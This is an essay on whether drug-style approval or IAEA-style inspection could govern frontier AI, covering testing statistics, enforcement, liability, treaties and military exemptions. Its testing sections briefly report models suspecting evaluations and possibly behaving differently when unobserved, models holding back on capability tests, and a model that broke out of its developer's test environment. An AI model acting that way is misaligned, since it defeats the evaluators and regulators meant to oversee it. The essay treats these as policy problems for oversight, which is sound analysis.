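After training, the company runs the agreed experiments and submits a dossier with all the results, including the bad ones. Outside testers repeat some of the experiments and try to break the model's safeguards. They also need access to a version of the model without safeguards, because an attacker may find a way to remove them. The regulator then checks the evidence against each line of the certification basis.

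If the model passes, Salvador's regulator issues a "deployment card" that lists the conditions of legal release and the safety and security measures the company must maintain. For this model, the card might allow access only through the company's servers, reserve the strongest hacking functions for verified security firms, and forbid the company from publishing the weights. Access could widen in stages, from a few hundred vetted customers to the public, as long as each stage passed without a serious incident.

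The card would also have to specify which changes need a new review. Correcting the model's spelling would not require one. Letting the model work unsupervised on customers' computers for a week probably should require one, even though the weights stay the same, and publishing the weights certainly should. The company could get routine updates approved in advance, as makers of medical AI do with change control plans.

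### The aviation variant

Salvador chose the FAA because of its safety record. By 2024, only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also used aviation as a model in a June 2026 essay explaining why he now wanted binding rules.

The FDA's drug reviewers rely mostly on results from patients, because nobody can predict all of a drug's effects from its molecular structure. Engineers can calculate much of how a wing will behave, so the FAA can divide an aircraft's safety into many separate requirements and accept a calculation or a test for each.

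The FAA's practice of checking aircraft at set stages of development would suit frontier AI better than its engineering methods would. Developers train models in a fairly standard sequence, so a regulator knows where to insert its checks. But a model is more like a drug than an aircraft in that no engineer can work out from its billions of weights how it will answer a new request. Salvador therefore lists writing a complete set of requirements and finding reliable experiments for each of them among the scheme's main challenges.

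Aviation also shows the risks of approving new designs as updates and letting companies check their own work. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Salvador's count leaves them out because it covers only American aviation. Boeing had the MAX certified as an update of a 1960s design, and the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. A US House committee later found that the company had withheld important information about a new flight-control system. An AI regulator short of staff would be tempted to treat new models as updates and to let developers do much of the checking.

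### How well frontier AI meets the conditions for approval

Carpenter and Ezell asked what made approval work for drugs and whether frontier AI had the same features. Approval needs a definable product, known firms, measurable risks, tests the regulator can observe, and rules it can enforce.

An AI model is hard to define as a product because customers can retrain it or build it into software that lets it use tools, and either may change its risks. Test results for one version may not hold for another, so a regulator could not simply combine evidence across versions as the FDA does across thousands of patients. Stein and Dunlop suggested that companies that deploy a model, as well as its developer, might need approval, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies often lack the expertise and inside information to test it.

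The law can supply part of a definition, as it did for drugs. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, counts the compute used for later fine-tuning towards its threshold. The bill also treats a new fine-tuning service or the release of weights as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is a workable start, but officials would still have to set criteria for borderline cases.

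AI comes closest to meeting the condition on firms. At launch prices, the chips for the hypothetical model would cost about $3 billion, which few companies can spend. But more efficient algorithms could let smaller organisations build dangerous models, and such organisations often lack the compliance departments that give regulators information about banks and drug companies. Supervision on the scale of banking would also require a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

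Risk is the hardest condition to meet. Nobody has a list of likely harms for AI like the one drug reviewers use, and testers tend to look for the disasters they already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran in housing finance before 2008, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

Testers know more about some AI models' abilities than they did in 2024. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. This result proves that the model can find such flaws, but it doesn't measure how likely someone is to use that ability to cause a catastrophe.

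AI tests are easier to hide than drug trials, because a developer can run them on its own servers and discard an unwelcome result. A law could fix this by requiring companies to log every safety test and open the logs to inspectors. Enforcement would be harder because, although a cloud company can notice a very large training run on its chips, an American regulator has no authority over a laboratory abroad.

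Carpenter and Ezell considered enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles to approval, though they did not conclude that it was impossible. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and regulators learned from weaker rules before they received a veto. But Carpenter and Ezell warned that this gradual path could fail for AI if the worst harms come early and are hard to recover from.

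### What a clean test result can establish

If the hypothetical model refuses all of 10,000 dangerous requests, it could still fail on up to 300,000 in a billion such requests, according to the rule of three, which gives a 95% confidence bound.

A test that finds no failures is even less reassuring when some users are hostile. If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 requests, a test of 10,000 requests has a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures, and an attacker who sends the same number has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal instead of choosing requests at random. Once someone finds a wording that works, others can copy it.

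Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations examine what a model chooses to do, and a model that behaves well when it suspects it is being observed might behave differently when it does not. If the regulator disregarded 96 per cent of 10,000 clean tests for this reason, 400 would remain, and the upper limit would rise from 300,000 failures in a billion uses to 7.5 million. Disregarding them all would be too harsh, since a model can suspect a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise, but nobody knows how much to discount the results.

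Testers can make a test look like ordinary use by replaying real work from customers. Carpenter and Ezell also mention examining a model's internal workings, which does not rely on its behaviour alone. In 2024, however, researchers were still unsure how much this could reveal about large models.

Tests of ability give a regulator stronger grounds for refusing a model that shows a dangerous ability than for approving one that doesn't. A model that breaks into a practice network can clearly do so. But a model that fails might still have the ability, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have held back.

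### Danger before release

Unlike an unapproved drug, which does little harm while it sits in a company's laboratory, an unreleased model may already be dangerous, because someone can steal its weights or the developer can use it internally. LawAI recounts that the attack on Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. An approval office that waited for a completed application would have learned about most of the danger too late. In the statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office introducing the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Erin Houchin cited a model that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

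Salvador would start regulation before training. The drawback is that the regulator would have to decide on a model that does not yet exist. It could check the company's security, staff and forecasts, so the first permission would be closer to a licence for the company than a judgement of the product. Later checks on intermediate versions would provide evidence about the model itself, but they would help only if the regulator could stop training when the results were bad.

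Internal use needs its own rule, because a company could keep its best model unreleased for a year and use it to design the next one without seeking approval. *Certified Safe* names unapproved deployment inside the company as a leading enforcement problem. Approval can also create new risks of theft, since outside testers need access to versions with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require these testers to protect the models in proportion to the damage a theft could do.

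### What "effective" could mean

The FDA requires a drug to be safe and to work for the uses stated on its label. Nobody could run a trial for each of the millions of things that people do with a general-purpose model. An AI regulator could judge only safety, as the FDA did between 1938 and 1962. Customers usually find out quickly whether a model writes good code, so they need less help from the state than patients do.

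The FRONTIER Act instead aims for risk controls good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the FDA's weighing of benefits against risks, but the numbers are much harder to find for AI models. If a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, then by the formula for drug approval the model should pass only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1 per cent. No existing test can distinguish a 0.5 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance.

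The comparison also depends on what people would use instead. If the new model is worth only $10 billion more than those already on sale, the acceptable chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Developers would have a strong incentive to count the full $100 billion.

An effectiveness requirement makes more sense for the safeguards. If a company claims that its filters stop amateurs from getting help with pathogens, the regulator can ask for evidence that they do and that they still let ordinary biologists work. That claim is narrow enough to test, and the company has to state it in advance.

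### The proposals of 2026

Amodei previously preferred rules that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take and how best to test for them, so detailed laws might have forced companies into pointless compliance work. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

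OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in the same month. The plan would give the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. In November, Amodei went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes letting the government block risky training and adding a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to build its successor.

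| Proposal | Trigger | Tester | Power to stop a model | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Over 10^25 FLOP, and over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | Options include a ban on further releases after specified violations | Risk reports at least every six months |
| Amodei, November | Frontier developers | Outside testers, with evaluators inside the companies | Government could block risky training | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
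| OpenAI | The most capable models | CAISI | None | A deadline set by law; the company may release the model if CAISI misses it |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for the largest companies | Private verifiers licensed by the government | Emergency orders only | Verifiers report at least every six months; orders last up to 45 days at first, then 90 |

The two companies' June plans and the bill are not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because a developer can release a model without waiting for approval. OpenAI's plan gives the government less power than the 1938 drug law, which let the FDA reject an application before a deadline. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the company would still decide whether to release the model. The company would have to publish the findings and explain its response, which might embarrass it into delaying a dangerous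 model.

The deadline also lets a government weaken the rule by cutting CAISI's budget. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement has real force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. A drug company, by contrast, has to keep waiting if the FDA is late, so the industry has a reason to want a well-staffed regulator.

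Anthropic offers lawmakers several options rather than a single design. An agency could act if a company failed to publish its reports, used an unqualified evaluator, or denied the evaluator enough time or access. It could also act if the company's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Optional limits on the agency include requiring it to go to court for any remedy and forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk.

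That second limit would protect companies from an overreaching official, but it would make the private evaluator's opinion decisive. Companies would have good reason to hire the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

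The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, but only for companies that have had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. A verifier can demand records and interview staff, and it reports to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill therefore covers models that are never released, which a rule tied to release would miss.

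The bill's ordinary rules are much weaker. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the day of release, but would not need anyone's approval to release it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this leaves the decision to release a high-risk model with companies that have a strong incentive to release it. Officials could also raise the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not lower it. If algorithms keep improving, developers could soon train a model with the same dangerous abilities using less compute than that, and the bill as written would give the department no way to cover it.

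In September 2026 the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closer to requiring approval before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy, which developers above a compute threshold would have to enter before putting a model on the market. The department already runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, so it has more experience with dangerous secrets than most agencies. The Foundation for American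 Innovation, a think tank, would have CAISI supply trusted test methods and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

### Delay

The FDA's standard review of a new drug takes ten months. If reviewing an AI model took as long, and the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a rival could match the hypothetical model by the end of the review with about 35,000 H100s instead of 87,000. A long review of a model that finds software flaws would also keep it from people who want to repair them. OpenAI says that companies learn from releasing models in small steps and would do less of this if each step required a full evaluation.

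Most of this delay is avoidable. Much of a drug trial is spent waiting for patients to get better or worse, while a computer can run thousands of AI tests in a day. The regulator can also agree on the tests during training, leaving only the final experiments for the end. Trials with human volunteers would take longer, as would repairs after a bad result, but the purpose of the review is to allow time for those repairs.

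The staff would be affordable too. If five developers each released four major models a year, and a team of 30 spent two months on each model, the agency would need about 100 testers. At $500,000 a year each, including equipment, they would cost $50 million a year. An earlier draft of the federal legislation would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Computing could raise the total, but it would still be small compared with what the companies spend on training.

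### The advantage to large companies

Approval costs burden small firms most. A $50 million review would take 0.5% of a $10 billion research budget but 50% of a $100 million one. Large companies might welcome rules that keep new rivals out, so it is reasonable to be wary of proposals written by the leading developers.

Exempting small companies would partly meet this objection. Anthropic's framework would exempt any company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending, whatever it trained. But a pathogen designed with a small company's model is just as dangerous, so an exemption based on money gives up some safety to protect competition. It might be better to apply the same safety standard to all models with the same abilities, while charging fees according to revenue and giving small developers free testing. Even then, five companies are easier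 to supervise than fifty, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, so officials would have to avoid keeping the number of firms low for their own convenience.

### Open-weight developers

Approval of an open-weight model is effectively permanent because nobody can recall the model after release. It would have to pass without its safeguards, after testers had tried to retrain it for harmful work. Many useful models that would pass if they ran only on their developers' servers might fail as open-weight releases.

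Supporters of open models can fairly argue that regulators should compare a model with what people can already download, because refusing approval protects nobody if equally capable weights are freely available. But this reasoning has the same weakness as the 510(k) route for medical devices, since a single model that a foreign company published without review could be used to justify every later release of similar ability.

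An American approval rule would also bind American open-weight developers while foreign ones could keep releasing models without approval. OpenAI suggests barring unevaluated frontier models from government systems, which would give foreign developers some reason to submit to testing but would not stop private users from downloading their models. The history of drug regulation is a little more encouraging. European countries long had looser rules for medicines than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell note that they moved towards the stricter American standard. However, foreign drug companies need the regulator's permission to reach American patients, while developers that give their weights away do not need access to a market.

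## Legal authority, enforcement and responsibility under each model

When a company sells a drug without approval, the FDA can ask federal courts to seize the stock, stop the sales and punish the people responsible. When a state hides nuclear material, the IAEA can only report it to other governments, which then decide what to do.

| | IAEA safeguards | FDA control of drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | A treaty and each state's consent | Acts of Congress |
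| Who must obey | States | Companies that make or sell drugs for the US market, and their managers |
| Who must prove what | The state declares its material; the agency reports whether it can confirm the declaration | The company proves safety and effectiveness before sale; the government proves violations afterwards |
| Power to inspect | Where the state's agreement allows | Factories and trial sites in the United States; foreign sites only if the host country lets inspectors in |
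| Power to refuse | Only the agency's own technical help | Approval to sell, and entry at the border |
| Power to order | The Board can tell a state to correct a breach but cannot make it | New studies, label changes and some recalls; courts can order more |
| Power to punish | Loss of aid and membership rights | Seizure, fines and prison, through the courts |
| Appeal | None against a finding that the agency cannot verify; arbitration for most other disputes | A hearing at the agency, then federal court |
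| Who answers for harm | The state, to other states | The company, to courts and patients |

### Treaty and statute

The IAEA has authority over a country because the country's government consented to it, and the government can withdraw that consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Only North Korea has done so. Members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A drug company can avoid the FDA's authority only by staying out of the United States, the world's largest drug market.

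An IAEA safeguards agreement binds the government, which must then make its own laboratories and power companies keep accounts and admit inspectors. The FDA deals with companies directly, and sometimes with the people who run them. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had left the cleaning to subordinates, but the court held that a manager with the power to prevent such a violation can be guilty without intending it. He was fined only $250, but the same rule applies to drug company executives, who can go to prison.

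It is a crime for an American manufacturer to refuse an FDA inspection, whereas a state that turns away IAEA inspectors breaks a commitment to other states.

### Who has to prove what

If a company's evidence for a drug is weak, the FDA keeps the drug off the market without having to show that it is dangerous. After approval, much of the burden of proof shifts to the government, which needs new evidence to withdraw the approval and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict anyone. But if the drug was never approved, prosecutors only have to show that the company sold it.

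An AI licence would simplify enforcement in the same way, because proving that a company released a model without permission is far easier than proving that the model could cause a catastrophe. The AI Now Institute points out that enforcement against AI companies in the United States often begins with a news story, a whistleblower or an outside audit. Officials then have to show that a company broke an existing law, often long after the harm occurred.

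Under safeguards, a state has to declare its material and help inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA's Board of Governors can act against a state without proof of a bomb programme if it finds that the state failed to cooperate or that the agency cannot verify that no material is missing. In this respect the burden of proof lies with the state, much as it lies with a drug company. But a state can keep running its centrifuges while doubts remain, whereas a drug company cannot sell its drug until they are resolved.

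### From an inspector to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report suspected non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of 35 member states. The Board decides most matters by majority vote, and no member has a veto. If it finds non-compliance, it must report the state to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It can also suspend the agency's aid to the state and recommend that the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto either step. These are also the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

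The first hard test was North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Inspectors' samples pointed to several separations over a few years, and American satellite images showed two hidden sites that appeared to hold the missing waste. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and in April the Board reported it to the Security Council.

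The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme for eight years, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty the next month. The agency had caught the false declaration within months of its first inspections, but the Council imposed its first broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the Board's first report.

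In Syria, by contrast, the agency missed a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 when it was almost complete. American intelligence concluded that North Korea had helped to build it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. The agency asked to see the site in 2008. Inspectors visited once that year and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria then kept them away. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

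The case ended because the government changed. Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026) reports that after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in 2024, the new authorities promised to help clear up the past. In August 2026 they led inspectors to the bombed site and to a second, undisclosed one. According to Zappei's *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (2026), the Board closed the case by consensus on 9 September. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on the same day.

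### What inspectors found in Iran

The agency's complaint against Iran was about old, undeclared work. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors sampled it the next year and found particles of processed uranium. By May 2025 the director general had concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad and two other places. According to the resolution in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the three sites had been part of a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it. The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared stocks, or kept it hidden.

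On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's failure to cooperate was non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The resolution passed with 19 votes in favour and 11 abstentions, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, DW reported. The Board put off reporting the matter to the Security Council and supported further talks between Iran and the United States.

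### What states did next

Israel began bombing Iran the next day and the United States later joined in, both without the Security Council's authorisation. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). A campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the timing does not show that the Board's finding caused the attack.

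The bombing also deprived the agency of much of its knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors were due to visit a newly announced enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began. They never reached it, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Iran suspended cooperation in late June under a new law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran later agreed on a procedure for inspectors to return to the bombed sites, but cancelled it after another Board resolution in November 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

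Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

The Board had a legal duty to report Iran but put off doing so for 15 months. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, calls the report mandatory and lists the meetings at which the Board postponed it to give Iran more time. At one of them, in June 2026, the Board noted that the agency could draw no conclusion about a large amount of highly enriched uranium, but still did not report Iran (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). It did so in September, when 23 states voted in favour, Russia, China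 and Niger voted against, and eight abstained.

Iran's foreign ministry replied that the alleged non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. The original finding came before the attacks and concerned the uranium traces, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to Security Council* (2026), so the attacks cannot have caused it. Iran's claim is stronger for the loss of access, since inspectors were working there until the bombing began. Its ambassador told the Board that safe access was "materially impossible", the Arms Control Association reports, but the four Western governments cite the director general as saying that no technical obstacle remains.

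The referral exposes Iran to further sanctions, but Russia and China can veto them (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic. At a Council meeting on 27 October, the director general, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to give inspectors access without further delay. In November he told the Board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran said it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed, but would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites.

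Iran was already under older UN sanctions, which had returned in 2025 despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Diplomats had planned for a veto when they wrote the 2015 nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the suspension but not to prolong it. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, though Russia and China refuse to recognise the result. An AI treaty could work the same way. For example, if a country blocked inspectors, chip exports to it could stop until the other parties voted to resume them.

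### How the FDA enforces its decisions

The FDA can refuse approval without involving a court, but for most punishments it depends on Justice Department lawyers to bring its cases. They can ask a judge to seize illegal products or to issue an injunction, an order that can close a production line until the company fixes it. They can also prosecute. A first offence without intent to deceive is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison, while fraud or a repeated offence can be a felony.

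The FDA can refuse a shipment at the border that appears to break the law, without having to prove a violation. It can also issue an import alert, which lets officials hold later shipments from the same factory without testing them.

The case of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, involved most of these powers. Inspectors found serious faults at two of its Indian factories, and in 2008 the FDA stopped imports of more than 30 drugs made there. In 2012 the company accepted a court order that kept the factories out of the American market until they met the standards. The next year its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felonies, including making false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Prosecutors did not charge any executives. The case ended about eight years after a whistleblower's first warnings, so the FDA can be as slow as the IAEA's Board, but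 most of the suspect drugs had stopped reaching American patients years earlier.

If the FDA refuses or withdraws an approval, the company can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court, which will check whether the decision was lawful and supported by enough evidence. A state has less protection against the IAEA. It can argue its case before the Board, and its safeguards agreement allows arbitration of many disputes, but not of a finding that the agency cannot verify the state's nuclear material. In practice, however, a state can ignore that finding, while a company that ignores a court order risks further penalties.

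The FDA's power is much weaker abroad. In 2008 a contaminated ingredient from China got into the blood thinner heparin, and American doctors reported dozens of deaths. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. When American inspectors later went to China, some suppliers refused them full access, and nobody ever established who had added the contaminant. The FDA could keep the product out of the United States, but it had no power to force a Chinese workshop to open its records.

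An AI regulator would find border control difficult because a model's weights arrive as an ordinary download, which customs officers can't hold as they would a crate of pills. The regulator could still act against foreign companies that sell access to their models by ordering American cloud providers, app stores and payment companies not to deal with them.

### Wasil and Brundage on an IAEA for AI

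The IAEA and its chemical counterpart, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can investigate violations but rely on powerful governments to punish them (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's privileges for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, but opposition in the Security Council blocked stricter measures. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

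Wasil's other example is the 2015 deal with Iran. Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections, and the other governments lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, because an inspectorate cannot stop a major power from leaving an agreement. Wasil suggests that a long period of imperfect compliance with an AI agreement could still be enough, since the agreement might only need to hold for a few decades while researchers learned how to control advanced systems.

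*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, which the AI policy researcher Brundage wrote in 2025 as bombs were falling on Iran, supports creating such a body. Brundage expects it to be easier to run than the IAEA in one respect, because there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, which makes advanced chips, and one ASML, which makes the machines used to produce them. An IAEA for AI would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. Brundage thinks the IAEA largely has both access and neutrality, but they did not prevent a war.

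Part of the trouble is what Brundage calls the "last mile". Inspectors can see a large enrichment plant but have much more trouble finding out whether a government has decided to build a weapon. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had. Similarly, an AI inspectorate might track the ten largest data centres but not the top thousand, and it might miss a company's decision to disable a safety feature that was slowing automated research.

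Time is the more serious difficulty. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI could be months, or it could be hours or less. The Board took 454 days to get from its finding on Iran to its report. In that time, a data centre like Anthropic and Amazon's in Indiana could complete about 110 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. An AI treaty would therefore need some measures that take effect without a vote, such as cutting the power to a site that refuses inspectors.

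The Iranian case is better evidence that inspection is not enough on its own than that inspection doesn't work. Brundage considers it plausible that the crisis would not have happened if the 2015 deal had still been in force. The inspectors were doing their job when the United States left the deal, and better techniques for checking centrifuges would not have prevented the withdrawal.

### What an AI law or treaty would need

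A treaty could restrain frontier AI only if the United States and China both accepted it, since their companies build the leading models. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate would normally have to approve it. The treaty would need to specify what each government must declare, where inspectors may go, what counts as a breach and what the consequences are. It would also need stricter withdrawal terms than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. Under those terms, a government could announce its withdrawal and train a 10^26 FLOP model on about 32,000 H100s before its obligations ended.

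Inspectors would also have to keep what they learned confidential. In November 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency's information must stay confidential. A register of the largest data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Satellites can already find most of the very large sites, but governments may hesitate to declare smaller or better-hidden ones.

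A national licensing law needs no foreign government's consent. It would have to define which act requires permission and make the developer prove that the act is safe enough. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's power depends on an approval step between a company and its customers, and that AI has no comparable step yet. For drugs, that step comes before marketing. The institute suggests that requiring approval before sale might be legally safer for AI, because the US Constitution protects speech. Neither requirement would cover a model that the company gives away or uses only internally, so the law would have to name release and internal use separately.

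Enforcement would also depend on money. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, according to the institute. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the consumer protection and competition laws that account for most American regulation of AI, had $430 million in 2023. Insurers reinforce the FDA's veto, and they could reinforce an AI regulator's by declining to cover businesses that use unapproved models.

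### Who would answer for a dangerous model

If an American company's model broke into a foreign hospital's network and patients died, under a treaty modelled on the IAEA's the US government would answer to other governments, and only if it had broken a promise, for example by failing to declare the model or to enforce agreed security rules. The company would have no direct duty to the agency, and the agency would not compensate the patients' families. Nuclear power has separate treaties for compensation, which make a plant's operator pay for an accident, up to a limit, even if it was not at fault.

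Under a law modelled on the FDA's, the company would be accountable. Releasing the model without permission would be an offence, whether or not anyone expected the harm. If the company had permission and had followed the conditions, it might have committed no offence, but the families could still try to sue.

FDA approval protects some companies from such lawsuits but not others. In 2009 the Supreme Court upheld a $6.7 million award to Diana Levine, a musician who had lost part of an arm after an injection of an approved drug. The court held that the FDA's approval of the label did not excuse the manufacturer from giving a stronger warning. A year earlier, it had ruled that makers of medical devices approved through the strict PMA route were largely immune from such claims. Congress would have to choose between these approaches for AI. Immunity would encourage companies to accept a demanding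 review, but victims would bear more of the cost of the regulator's mistakes. Lawsuits can also reveal hidden evidence, since a court can make a company hand over internal documents.

Families would often struggle to prove which company was at fault, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished product. The AI Now Institute also distinguishes the users of an AI system from its subjects, the people it is used on. A patient takes a drug on a doctor's advice, but the patients in the hospital had no dealings with the model or its developer.

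Lawmakers could divide responsibility for open-weight AI models much as they did for product tampering after the 1982 Tylenol poisonings. Somebody put cyanide into bottles of the painkiller in shops around Chicago, killing seven people. The manufacturer had done nothing wrong in its factory. Congress made tampering with such products a federal crime, and the FDA required packaging that made tampering easier to see. Under a similar division for AI, a person who strips the safeguards from a model and uses it for an attack would be guilty of the attack, while the developer would have to show before release that the safeguards were reasonably hard to remove. That may be impossible for current open-weight models.

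### Military AI

Both models would probably leave out military AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the weapons of the five recognised nuclear powers, and its other members may withdraw submarine fuel from safeguards. If an AI treaty made similar exceptions, the United States and China could each move a forbidden training run to a military data centre and refuse inspections. A product regulator would also miss the run, because the military would not be selling anything. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

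The FDA has some power over the armed forces. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from forcing troops to take an anthrax vaccine, because the FDA had not properly approved it for use against inhaled anthrax. The Pentagon could make the programme compulsory again only after the agency had completed its approval. An AI law could likewise cover commercial models that the military buys. But the FDA has no authority over weapons, and a civilian AI office would be unlikely to get a veto over a model that the Pentagon built to attack enemy networks.

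Governments can agree by treaty to open military sites to inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their declared stockpiles, which the United States finished doing in 2023. A member can also demand an inspection of a suspected site at 12 hours' notice, though no government is known to have used this right. The convention's members had agreed to give up chemical weapons completely, whereas no major power has offered to give up military AI. Negotiators would therefore have to decide which military training runs to forbid, then persuade each government to let inspectors look for them inside its bases.

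## US government control of AI model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market and delayed a third, although no American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Officials acted as gatekeepers, as the FDA does, but without the rules that govern the FDA.

### From an FDA comparison to a voluntary order

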